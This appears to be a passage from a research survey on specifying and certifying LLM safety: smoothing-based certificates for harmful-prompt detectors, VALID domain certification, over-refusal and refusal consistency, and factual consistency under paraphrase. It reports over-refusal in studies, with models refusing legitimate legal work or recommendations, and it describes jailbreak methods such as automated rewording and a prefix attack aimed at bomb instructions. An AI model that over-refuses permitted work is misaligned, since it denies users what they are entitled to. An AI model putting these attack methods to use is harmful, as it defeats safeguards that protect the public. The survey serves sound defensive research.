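Randomized smoothing can provide this guarantee for text by hiding tokens. For example, a system can smooth a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Given a twenty-token prompt, the system makes many copies, hides each token in each copy with probability β = 0.9, runs the filter on every copy and returns the majority verdict.

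Now let someone replace two tokens of the prompt, and compare the two versions with the same positions hidden. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both replaced tokens are hidden. The two copies are then identical and get the same verdict. The share of "harmful" votes can therefore change by at most 0.19. In general, if the share is p for the original prompt, then after any d substitutions it is at least

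p − (1 − βᵈ).

If 95% of the original copies are labeled harmful, at least 76% still are after two substitutions, and at least 54% after five. After six, the bound falls to 48%, so the guarantee covers up to five substitutions. It holds for every choice of positions and replacement words. Only the share p is statistical, because the system has to estimate it from a sample of copies.

The drawback is that the filter receives only about two of the twenty tokens in each copy. If the system hid only half of the tokens, the guarantee would not hold for even one substitution, because 0.95 − 0.5 is less than one half.

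In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) reduce this drawback by replacing the majority vote with a much lower threshold. Their method, DiffTextPure, alters random tokens in each copy of the prompt, uses a second model to repair the text, and passes the result to a detector of harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the detector's average score over all copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.000046. Because this threshold is so low, the method needs to alter only a tenth of the tokens.

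They tried both hiding tokens and replacing them with random ones. For random replacement, they calculate the guarantee by assuming the most fragile detector that fits the measured average. This detector gives high scores to copies that the original prompt produces often and the edited prompt produces rarely. The method therefore sorts the copies by the ratio of the original prompt's probability to the edited prompt's, from highest to lowest, and assigns high scores in that order until they account for the measured average. This gives the best bound that can be proved from the average alone. For vocabularies as large as a language model's, the result is nearly the same as for hiding tokens.

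On 50 harmful requests, the guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 substitutions with random replacement and 2.00 with hidden tokens. The averages for detectors based on three smaller models ranged from 1.00 to 1.92. Each prompt required a million altered copies.

The budget could not have been much larger. Even if the detector gave every altered copy the maximum score, the bound after d substitutions would be 0.1ᵈ when the system hides a tenth of the tokens, which is above the threshold for four substitutions but below it for five. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average budget to zero. The low threshold could also cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it using harmless prompts but did not measure the false alarm rate on separate data.

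### From verdicts to generated answers

For a text generator, the votes have to be for answers. Seferis and colleagues add noise to a picture, use an oracle to group the resulting answers, and pick the largest group. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as opening its gripper, the oracle only has to correct typing errors.

With only two groups, harmful and harmless, the vote produces a verdict instead of an answer, and the guarantee applies to the majority verdict. If 60% of the answers to noisy pictures are harmless, the verdict is "harmless", but a user who receives a single random answer gets a harmful one 40% of the time.

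Seferis and colleagues tested this version on LLaVA 1.6, using requests and pictures from an earlier attack in which altered pictures made models comply with harmful requests. They also studied how many samples the method needs. With n samples, the certified radius is on average about

1 − 1.64 × z/√n

times what it would be with unlimited samples, where z depends on the confidence level and is about 3.3 in their experiments. The formula predicts that 100 samples give 49% of the radius that 10,000 give, and they measured about 50%. On four graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds, which is slow for a chatbot but not absurd.

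This method suits pictures because a little random noise rarely changes what they show, whereas text has no direct equivalent, as Seferis and colleagues point out. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) handle inputs that pair a picture with a caption by adding noise to the picture and altering tokens in the caption. They apply this to a safety filter for memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together.

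Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case for changes to the caption and the picture together, because separate guarantees for each would not be enough. Suppose 95% of the noisy copies are labeled unsafe, and that changing either the caption or the picture can lower this share to 65%. Either change alone would leave a majority labeled unsafe, but both together could lower the share to 35%. Their guarantee still applies to the filter's verdict, and they still measure changes to the caption by counting tokens.

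Chen and colleagues also consider smoothing the prompt of a text generator and having an oracle judge the answers. They call this formulation general but expect it to be difficult in practice, and their experiments cover only detectors. The formula above shows one reason for the difficulty. A detector can legitimately use a very low threshold, but for a generator that answers one randomly altered copy of the prompt, the bound is the guaranteed probability of a safe answer. If the system hides 10% of the tokens, a single substitution reduces that guarantee to 10%, even for a model that never failed on the original prompt. Hiding 90% of the tokens would raise the guarantee to 90%, but the model could hardly give a useful answer to what remained.

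*CluCERT* comes closer to generated text, but only for short, fixed-form answers. It asks ChatGPT-3.5 to classify film reviews and news articles, and to solve school mathematics problems by returning only the final number. The output set is a single label or number, so no semantic oracle is needed. The method has a language model select the most important words of the input. It then makes 1,000 copies with some words replaced by similar ones, and discards those whose embeddings lie outside the largest cluster. On average, it certified answers against 1.58 word substitutions for film reviews, 3.51 for news and 1.16 for mathematics.

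These certificates are weaker than they look. The bound contains a factor for how often a substitution changes the answer, and *CluCERT* approximates this factor by assuming that two events are independent. The approximation can be too low, so the bound is not sound. The proof also assumes that two prompts produce identical copies whenever the words that differ between them are masked. This is true if the replacements depend only on the unmasked words, but a dictionary synonym depends on the masked word. Finally, the guarantee counts changes to the selected words, but changing the original text might change which words the language model selects.

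### Do real paraphrases fit inside the budget?

Most paraphrases fall outside these guarantees. They often differ in length from the original, and Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover insertions or deletions. Even when the lengths match, a full restatement takes far more than two substitutions.

As with edit distance, the budget includes prompts it shouldn't. If a detector's guarantee for "How do I make a bomb?" covers one substitution, the detector provably flags "How do I make a cake?" as harmful. A larger budget would make it flag more harmless questions.

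Chen and colleagues use this to set a limit on what a detector should achieve. If K is the smallest number of tokens whose removal makes a request harmless, a detector that is right about every prompt within its budget cannot have a budget above K − 1. By their annotation, this limit averages 2.12 for the 50 requests, and the best detector has almost reached it, at 2.02. Better mathematics would therefore raise the budget very little here. They conclude that substitutions are a poor measure of meaning and that future methods may need a semantic measure.

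Longer prompts allow more substitutions before the meaning is lost, but the guarantee does not grow as much. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their limit on substitutions rose to 14.6, but the guarantee for a detector based on Llama 3 8B reached only 6.84 with a quarter of the tokens hidden. The threshold again caps the guarantee, here at seven substitutions for a prompt of any length, because 0.25⁷ is above the threshold of 0.000046 and 0.25⁸ is below it.

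A developer might instead create the copies with a paraphraser, so that the system votes over rewordings. The votes for two prompts could then differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of rewordings. If the two distributions shared 90% of their probability, the vote could shift by at most 0.1. But a worst-case guarantee requires such a bound for every pair of prompts with the same meaning, and a paraphraser is a language model that nobody can verify in this way. For hidden tokens, the bound 1 − βᵈ follows from counting positions, but no similar calculation exists for rewordings.

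### A bound that holds for every prompt

A guarantee that covers all prompts makes it unnecessary to decide which ones share a meaning. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain one for systems that should stay on a single topic, such as a chatbot for health questions. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small reference model G that learned only from texts on the permitted topic. It answers a prompt x as follows:

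1. L proposes an answer y with N tokens.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives to this answer, and G(y), the probability that G gives to the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, the system returns y. The number k is a limit that the developer has chosen.
4. Otherwise the system rejects y and starts again. After T rejections, it declines to answer.

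Write M(y | x) for the probability that the whole system returns y. If L(y | x) is greater than 2ᵏᴺG(y), the system rejects y every time, so M(y | x) is zero. If it is not greater, then L proposes y with a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺG(y) in each round. There are at most T rounds, so in either case

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The bound holds for every prompt, including paraphrases, jailbreaks, prompts in any language and strings of random characters, because the prompt does not appear on the right-hand side.

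Suppose that k = 5 and T = 1, and that someone tries to get 20 tokens of advice on tax fraud from the health chatbot. G was not trained on such text and gives its tokens an average probability (a geometric mean) of 1 in 4,096, or 2⁻¹². The chatbot then produces this text with a probability of at most 2^((5 − 12) × 20) = 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. For a typical health answer of the same length, with an average probability of 1 in 8 per token, the bound is 2⁴⁰, which is greater than 1 and so imposes no restriction. A successful jailbreak makes L much more likely to produce the tax advice, but this raises the ratio, so the system rejects it.

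In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B for L and trained a model with 184 million parameters for G. They used replies to general knowledge questions on other subjects as the forbidden answers. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of acceptable medical texts, 95% of the forbidden answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Similar experiments with Shakespeare's plays and computing news gave the same result.

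The model gives fewer good answers when the bounds are stricter. It scored 73.4% on a test of medical questions without restrictions. The score fell to 66.7% when the bound for every forbidden text in the test set had to be at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when it had to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. G could not replace L, because its answers are far worse, but it only has to recognise the topic.

A bound on each forbidden text is a much weaker guarantee than a bound on all of them together. A service that handles ten requests per second answers about 315 million a year. If a text has a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the service should produce it about once a year at most, even if every request is an attack. But a piece of forbidden advice can be worded in a thousand ways. If each wording had a bound close to 3 × 10⁻⁹, the service could give that advice about a thousand times a year without exceeding any of the bounds.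 Emde and colleagues consider adding up the bounds over all forbidden texts, but reject this as intractable because there are too many texts and nobody can describe the set precisely.

The sum would be much easier to handle if the system used the same limit for every length. Suppose it accepts y only if L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y). Adding up the bounds over a set F of forbidden texts gives

M(F | x) ≤ T × c × G(F),

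where G(F) is the probability that G itself writes a forbidden text. A developer can estimate this by sampling from G and checking the samples with an oracle. If 10 million samples contain no forbidden text, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ for G(F). With c = 1,024 and T = 1, the system then produces forbidden text at most 0.04% of the time, whatever the prompt.

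A fixed limit also rejects good long answers. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L assigns each token of an acceptable text a probability of 0.1 and G assigns it 0.05. The ratio doubles with each token, so it reaches 1,024 after ten, and the system would reject every longer answer of this kind. VALID therefore lets the limit grow with length. But for 20-token answers and k = 5, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and no feasible number of samples could show that G(F) is small enough to compensate.

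### Likelihood and meaning

Because G doesn't take the prompt as input, the method can enforce only rules that don't depend on the prompt, such as "never give advice on tax fraud", and not rules like "answer the question correctly". Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a reasonable reply to a question about how often a tax report is due, but bad advice on how often to shower. G gives the text the same probability in both cases. They suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the second reply would mention showering and G would give it a low probability. This puts more of the meaning in the answer itself, but it depends on L following its training.

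Even within the answer, likelihood measures how typical a text is of G's training data, which is related to the text's topic but not its truth. A medical reference model will probably give similar probabilities to "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Never take this medicine with alcohol", since both look like medical text. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A health chatbot with a VALID certificate may therefore give dangerous advice.

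The system can also make the opposite error. It might reject correct medical advice written as a rhyming poem, because the poem would be unlikely under a model trained on research abstracts. Small balls around a reference answer have both faults. But a ball is useful only if the developer can prove that the model's answers stay inside it, whereas VALID's bound holds by construction for a language model of any size.

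An attacker can still look for forbidden texts with a high bound. Emde and colleagues discuss an attack in which the attacker prompts L to begin its answer with a meaningless string and then explain how to build a bomb. The string might raise the probability G assigns to whatever follows. The inequality would still hold for the combined text, but the bound could be much larger than for the ordinary texts in the test set. Emde and colleagues consider the attack difficult because the attacker cannot see G's probabilities and G's training data contained nothing about bombs. A developer worried about a particular string can compute the bound directly, since this requires only G.

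## Can consistent refusal of rephrased harmful requests be specified and checked?

VALID can stop a chatbot from discussing a whole topic because its bound does not depend on the prompt. A general-purpose model has a harder task because it should refuse to help forge a passport but explain how to replace a lost one. Its specification therefore has to define both what counts as a refusal and the set of requests the model should refuse.

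### What counts as a refusal?

The simplest output set contains one fixed sentence. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna to reply to any medical query only with "As an AI language model, I am not authorized to provide medical advice", and to answer everything else normally. They then searched the answers for that sentence. The model did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.64 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). Even this score overstates the model's performance, because in several cases it gave the sentence and then explicit medical advice, which a text search counts as a success.

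Disclaimers are no better a guide to models newer than Vicuna. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examines how 41 models answer questions about mental health. Only 11% of 35,055 answers included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share was below 2% for 21 of the models and 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, so a search for such statements would mostly detect stylistic differences between models.

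A definition can instead require the answer to decline openly, to contain no harmful detail, or both. The table applies these definitions to possible answers to the passport request.

| Answer | Declines openly | No harmful detail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't help with that", then working instructions | Yes | No | No |
| A warning that forgery is a crime, with advice on replacing a lost passport | No | Yes | No |
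| Incoherent text | No | Yes | No |

Incoherent answers do occur, as when steering with the Safety Polytope garbled Ministral's output under attack.

Researchers distinguish refusal from compliance in different ways. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, have a language model judge whether answers are refusals. Under their instructions, an answer is compliance if it includes harmful details, even if it is incomplete or expresses concern, and a refusal if it offers only safe alternatives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, also judge the content the model provides, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. They distinguish full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance.

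*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses two rubrics that give opposite labels to an answer containing a disclaimer followed by the requested information. Such an answer counts as compliance if the request was harmful and as a refusal if it was harmless. Each rule is the cautious choice for its own test, but a model that answered every request in full after a disclaimer would appear to comply with every harmful request and refuse every harmless one. *NodeSyn* (2026) avoids this problem for medical questions by putting answers with both a disclaimer and specific instructions in a separate category.

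Partial compliance is uncommon, but it can determine whether a model meets a specification that tolerates few failures. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The models refused in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partially in 4%. A provider's filter blocked most of the rest. If the tolerated failure rate were 1%, a model that gave partial answers 4% of the time and otherwise refused would pass only if the oracle accepted partial answers.

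About 10% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected were implicit, so the reader had to infer that the model would not do what was asked. An oracle that required an explicit refusal would reject these responses even when they contained nothing harmful.

### Why refusals are easier to recognise than correct answers

A correct answer depends on the question, but "I can't help with that" is an acceptable reply to any harmful request, so the oracle has few meanings to recognise. Two researchers working with Li labelled 100 answers as full, partial or no compliance and agreed on every one. GPT-5.5, used as the judge, matched their labels on 95.

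Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that the first few tokens are usually enough to tell whether a model is refusing, and they use this to protect refusals from random sampling. At a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more probable, seven models kept only 91.9% of the refusals they gave when always choosing the most likely token. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

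The method generates the model's most likely answer and, as it does so, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the text no longer matches any of them, the system discards it and samples an answer in the usual way. Otherwise, it returns the most likely answer in full. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%.

The method could also make verification easier. Refusal was hard to prove with BEAVER because the probability was spread over many wordings. When the gate returns the most likely answer, a single oracle check determines whether r(x) is 0 or 1. The system can still sample freely on other prompts.

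However, an early sign of refusal shows only that the model is declining. Once an answer contains "I can't help with that", every continuation satisfies a definition that requires only an open decline, even if the next sentence gives the harmful detail. The gate has the same problem, because an answer that starts with a known refusal opening fits the list whatever comes next. If partial compliance has to count as a failure, the verifier must follow answers to their end before accepting them as harmless, and it loses most of the advantage of early recognition.

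### Covering rewordings means covering harmless requests

Kim and Kim give the example of "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" These questions differ by one word, while a rewording of the first might share almost no words with it. Frias found that encoders usually place a text closer to a copy with one crucial word changed than to a full restatement. A region around the house question wide enough to include its restatements will therefore probably include the balloon question too.

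If the region contains the balloon question, a model guaranteed to refuse everything in the region must refuse that question too. A more powerful verifier would not help, because the specification itself requires the wrong behaviour.

Casadio and colleagues accept this drawback in their filters. They argue that mistakenly refusing a harmless question is inconvenient but neither unsafe nor illegal. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that must never give medical advice, but much less so for a general assistant.

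Training can produce the same conflict. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful requests and refusals. After training with 256 refusals that consisted only of a standard statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of harmless questions that looked dangerous. With 2,048 such refusals, it answered 18%. Its compliance with harmful requests, already only 2% to 3%, fell to 1% or less. In another experiment, they added the refusal statement only to responses to requests that contained a particular word, such as "kill" or "steal". The trained model then refused more harmless questions containing that word, but its behaviour on other questions hardly changed, so it had apparently learned to react to the word.

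Training on explanations without the refusal statement led to less over-refusal. The same model answered 65% of the harmless questions, compared with 40% when the training responses contained both parts. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. But a model trained this way may refuse without the statement that makes refusals easy to detect. In response to the house question, it only called the act illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help.

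Harmfulness can also depend on who is asking and why. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers when a patient or caregiver described a situation, and in 66% when a clinician described the same one. This difference is sensible, but a relational property that treated the two versions as paraphrases would forbid it.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more legitimate legal work when the prompt included an explanation that it came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the explanation didn't remove the effect, but it could change its size. For the model Apertus, a different wording of the lawyer's explanation raised refusals of one group of requests from 34 to 57. A developer therefore has to decide separately whether a stated purpose should affect the answer and whether its wording may affect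 it.

### ParaGuard and the harmless side of the boundary

Most tests of over-refusal measure how many harmless prompts a model refuses, but not whether it would have answered the same request if it were worded differently. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built the ParaGuard dataset to study this. They took 2,000 prompts from three collections of harmless requests that look risky and generated five variants of each by changing words, tone or the strength of alarming keywords.

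A variant had to pass three automatic checks. Its embedding had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, and its character overlap with the original could not exceed 0.90, which excluded near-copies. Its risk score, which combined three classifiers, had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70. These checks are rather loose. A similarity of 0.60 allows the two embeddings to be about 53 degrees apart, and classifiers are probably least sure that a prompt is harmless when its score is near the middle of the risk scale.

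Anonto and colleagues put each prompt inside a fixed safety instruction and always took the most likely answer. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They then computed a confusion score for each pair,

0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × contrast,

where drift is the average distance between the vectors of matching tokens, shift is the difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens, and contrast is the scaled difference in how surprising the two prompts are to the model. The average over the five pairs is the score of the refused prompt.

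| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Mean score of refused prompts | Refused prompts scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
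| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in consistency. Their main example is Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which refused almost the same number of prompts but have very different figures in the last column. The threshold causes most of this difference. The mean scores differ by only 0.067, but individual scores vary so little (standard deviation below 0.04) that a threshold of 0.75 falls in the middle of one model's scores, while nearly all of the other model's scores are on one side of it.

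The score is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it rises as the refused prompt and the answered prompts become less alike. Refusing one prompt while answering an almost identical one would be the clearest inconsistency, yet that pair would score close to zero. The answered prompts also don't have to be paraphrases of the refused one, since the search covers the whole dataset. A model that refuses most prompts, such as Llama 2, leaves fewer answered prompts near each refused one, which may raise its score.

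A breakdown for Mistral 7B raises further doubts. Anonto and colleagues report that refusals of risky-looking prompts were the least confused. In their table, 27.8% of those refusals reached the threshold, compared with 27.3% in a low-risk group. Both groups had low word overlap with the original prompts. The rates in the two groups with high overlap were 59.4% and 64.3%, so overlap explains the pattern better than risk does. Judging from the refusal rates, each group also contains only 11 to 32 refusals.

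A simpler measure would be the share of clusters in which a model refuses some wordings and answers others. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 204 prompts, so at most 204 of the roughly 2,000 clusters can contain both refusals and answers, and the model answered every wording in at least about nine out of ten clusters. The Llama 2 models refused thousands of prompts, so their refusal counts don't limit this share in the same way.

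The labels are also rough, because any answer containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot" counts as a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that a language-model judge detected refusals better than keyword matching. Since every ParaGuard prompt is meant to be harmless, the results don't measure how reliably the models refuse harmful ones.

### How framing changes refusal

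Larger effects appear when the framing of a request changes. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used nine templates to ask models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b never refused when asked to list a few well-regarded options by name. When asked which one it would pick for a family member or trust most, it refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

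Its overall refusal rates, 31% for doctors and 40% for nursing homes, don't show this split. If all nine templates belong to one prompt set, the model violates any relational property with η below 0.64. A list of well-regarded doctors differs from personal advice, which could justify separate sets, but the user wants a name in either case and would find it hard to see why one question works and the other doesn't. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the templates belong together before anyone runs a test.

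The effect depends on the model and the task. Ibrahim and Zaki found that GPT-5.6-terra rarely refused any of the five templates they tried. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), older models often refused to judge whether a text was offensive if the prompt didn't insist on an answer, and Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

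### Harmful requests and consistency training

The largest measured change in refusal rates for harmful requests comes from deliberate attacks. *Adversarial Reframing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 846 of 1,390 requests for hazardous information (61%) as originally written, but only 15 (about 1%) after an automated method reworded them to avoid refusal.

This doesn't show how often ordinary users would get past a refusal by accident, because the method searched for wordings that work. A count of refusals also doesn't show how many of the answers contained harmful detail. If a rewording removes what made a request dangerous, the model is right to answer it. Still, the drop is so large that a refusal rate measured on the original wordings can't support any claim about wordings designed to get past a refusal.

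Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train models to ignore text that someone has added around a request, such as a fictional scenario. They pair each clean prompt with a version wrapped in such text. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Because the model writes its own training answers, nobody has to maintain a separate set of approved refusals that could become outdated.

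Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal vectors instead. It minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the vector at a given layer and token, and h₀ is the corresponding vector from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such additions, and BCT reduced successful attacks more than ACT did.

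These methods train for a relational property, so a model that complies with the clean prompt learns to comply with the wrapped one too. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training strengthens existing good behaviour but doesn't add new good behaviour. A developer therefore has to check the model's responses to the clean prompts first.

Paraphrases also differ from wrappers, which usually leave the original request intact. A paraphrase may share little more than the final marker with the original, so ACT has almost nothing to compare. BCT needs only two prompts that should get the same answer, so a developer could use it to train a model on paraphrases.

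Neither method provides a guarantee. Even if ACT made all the shared vectors identical, the model could still use the added text while generating its answer. Irpan and colleagues tested a stronger intervention on Gemma 2 2B to stop it from agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They replaced the wrapped prompt's vectors with those of the clean prompt at every layer and position in the prompt. The model avoided agreeing with the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the intervention. They attribute the remaining cases partly to text that the model could still use after the prompt had ended.

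### A specification for the passport request

With these choices made, the developer's specification could read as follows.

1. The system is a fixed model with a fixed system prompt, and it always returns the most likely answer.
2. The set H contains 1,000 wordings of the request for help with forging a passport. People have read all of them and removed any that had become harmless.
3. The set B contains 1,000 harmless requests that look similar, such as questions about replacing a lost passport or about the history of forgery.
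4. An answer to a prompt in H is acceptable if it openly declines and contains nothing that would help a forger. An answer to a prompt in B is acceptable if it gives the information requested.
5. Every answer to a prompt in H must be acceptable, as must at least 95% of the answers to prompts in B.

The absolute property for H already implies the relational property, so the specification doesn't need to include the relational one separately. The condition on B rules out a model that refuses everything.

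A developer can check all of this today, because there are 2,000 prompts with one answer each and people can read every answer. The result is a worst-case guarantee for the listed prompts, and it is as reliable as the readers. The condition on H could also use stricter definitions of harmful detail than a language-model judge can apply dependably.

Sampling makes the same check far more expensive. Suppose the requirement is that the model refuses each wording in H at least 99% of the time, and the developer wants 95% confidence in all 1,000 results together. One way is to allow each wording a 0.005% chance of a wrong verdict. With no failures in n samples, this requires

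0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.00005, so n ≥ 986,

or almost a million answers in total. People can't read that many, and an automatic judge that errs on 5% of answers, as GPT-5.5 did in the test by Li and colleagues, is too inaccurate to confirm a failure rate of 1% without further correction. Refusal-gated decoding would avoid most of this work, because every wording on which the gate holds has a single answer.

For wordings outside H, the developer can only bound the share of new wordings from a paraphraser that the model fails to refuse. That bound doesn't cover someone who keeps rewording the request until the model complies.

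## Can factual answers that stay the same under paraphrase be specified and checked?

Unlike a refusal, a factual answer has to match a reference that depends on the question. If the question is precise, all its wordings share the same reference. For example, the reference for "What is the most paracetamol a healthy adult can take in 24 hours?" might be 4,000 mg. The absolute property requires a chatbot to give this amount with probability at least 1 − δ for every wording, while the relational property only requires its answers to the different wordings to agree.

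### A model can be consistently wrong

A chatbot that answers "6,000 mg" to every wording has the relational property, and so does one that always declines to answer. Faghih and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results within only 4% of the paraphrase sets, compared with 30% for GPT-4.1, but it answered just 0.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4.1. Declining explains Llama's consistency, as it declined 95% of the questions in a subset for which a breakdown is available.

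Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated answers to a single wording. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample than smaller models did, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. As expected, semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for self-consistent ones.

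Different models tend to repeat different errors, so a second model can help detect them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But a second model cannot replace a reference answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that, on business and finance questions, judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly when the judges could have answered the question correctly themselves.

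*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from 37% to 14%, but the remaining errors were harder to detect from disagreement between samples.

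A developer who has a reference answer should therefore specify correctness, which already implies agreement.

### Which answers are correct?

The output set must include every acceptable way of stating the reference answer. The table shows how three oracles would treat some possible answers if they worked as designed. Exact match accepts only the string "4,000 mg". The entailment test requires the answer and the reference to entail each other. The judge is a language model that follows the grading rules of SimpleQA and its revision, SimpleQA Verified.

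| Answer | Should it pass? | Exact match | Entailment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4,000 mg" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Correct |
| "4 g" | Yes | Fail | Pass | Correct |
| "4,000 mg, with at least four hours between doses" | Yes | Fail | Fail | Correct |
| "I think it's 4,000 mg" | Yes | Fail | Fail | Correct |
| "3,000 mg, or maybe 4,000 mg" | No | Fail | Fail | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Depends on the use | Fail | Fail | Not attempted |
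| "4,000 mg, and alcohol makes no difference" | No | Fail | Fail | Depends on the rules |

Exact match is useful for verification because it accepts no bad answers, although it rejects three good ones. The developer can add other strings to the list, such as "4 g" and "4 grams". If the model gives the three complete answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then r(x) is at least 0.9, and this bound doesn't depend on a classifier or judge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also represents an answer by a set of phrasings, but scores it by the most probable one to test whether a model can state the fact in any form. A guarantee needs the sum of their probabilities, because a user may receive any of the phrasings.

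The entailment test rejects the advice on timing because the reference doesn't entail it. A one-way test would accept the advice, but also the false remark about alcohol.

The judge handles most of these cases, but its rules are unclear about the false remark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, defines an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference and doesn't contradict it. The remark about alcohol contradicts nothing in the reference, so the answer is correct by this definition. But the grader's instructions, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints, allow hedging only if the answer contains no incorrect information. *Cortex* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having its judge mark an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim. The judge then needs facts about paracetamol and alcohol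 that aren't in the reference.

Even on simple cases, the judge may not be accurate enough to confirm a low failure rate. *SimpleQA* reports that a manual reading of 300 graded answers found two disagreements with the grader. If the 300 were a random sample, the grader's true error rate could be as high as 2.4%. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, reports that earlier grading classed some errors, including irrelevant answers, as "not attempted". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) lets its judge answer "unknown" and averages three sampled grades. This should reduce random mistakes, but it doesn't make the verdict deterministic.

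Numbers also need a tolerance. The original SimpleQA grader required them to match the reference to its last significant figure, while *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) includes an acceptable range in each reference answer. A range of a few percent suits a city's population but not a maximum dose, for which an answer of 4,200 mg should fail. Once the range is fixed, a program can convert units and check the number without a judge.

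A specification should limit wrong answers and refusals to answer separately. For each wording x, let c(x), w(x) and a(x) be the probabilities of a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer, which sum to 1. A limit on w(x) alone would permit a chatbot that never answers. A minimum for c(x) alone would treat "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer, even a dangerous one such as advice to take an overdose. The difference matters in practice. When Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question before answering it, GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but it also declined far less often, and its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

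Some questions can't have such an output set. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA requires each question to have a single answer that is supported by evidence and doesn't change over time. Official advice on doses can change, so the specification must give the source and date of its reference.

### Agreement on what the question asked

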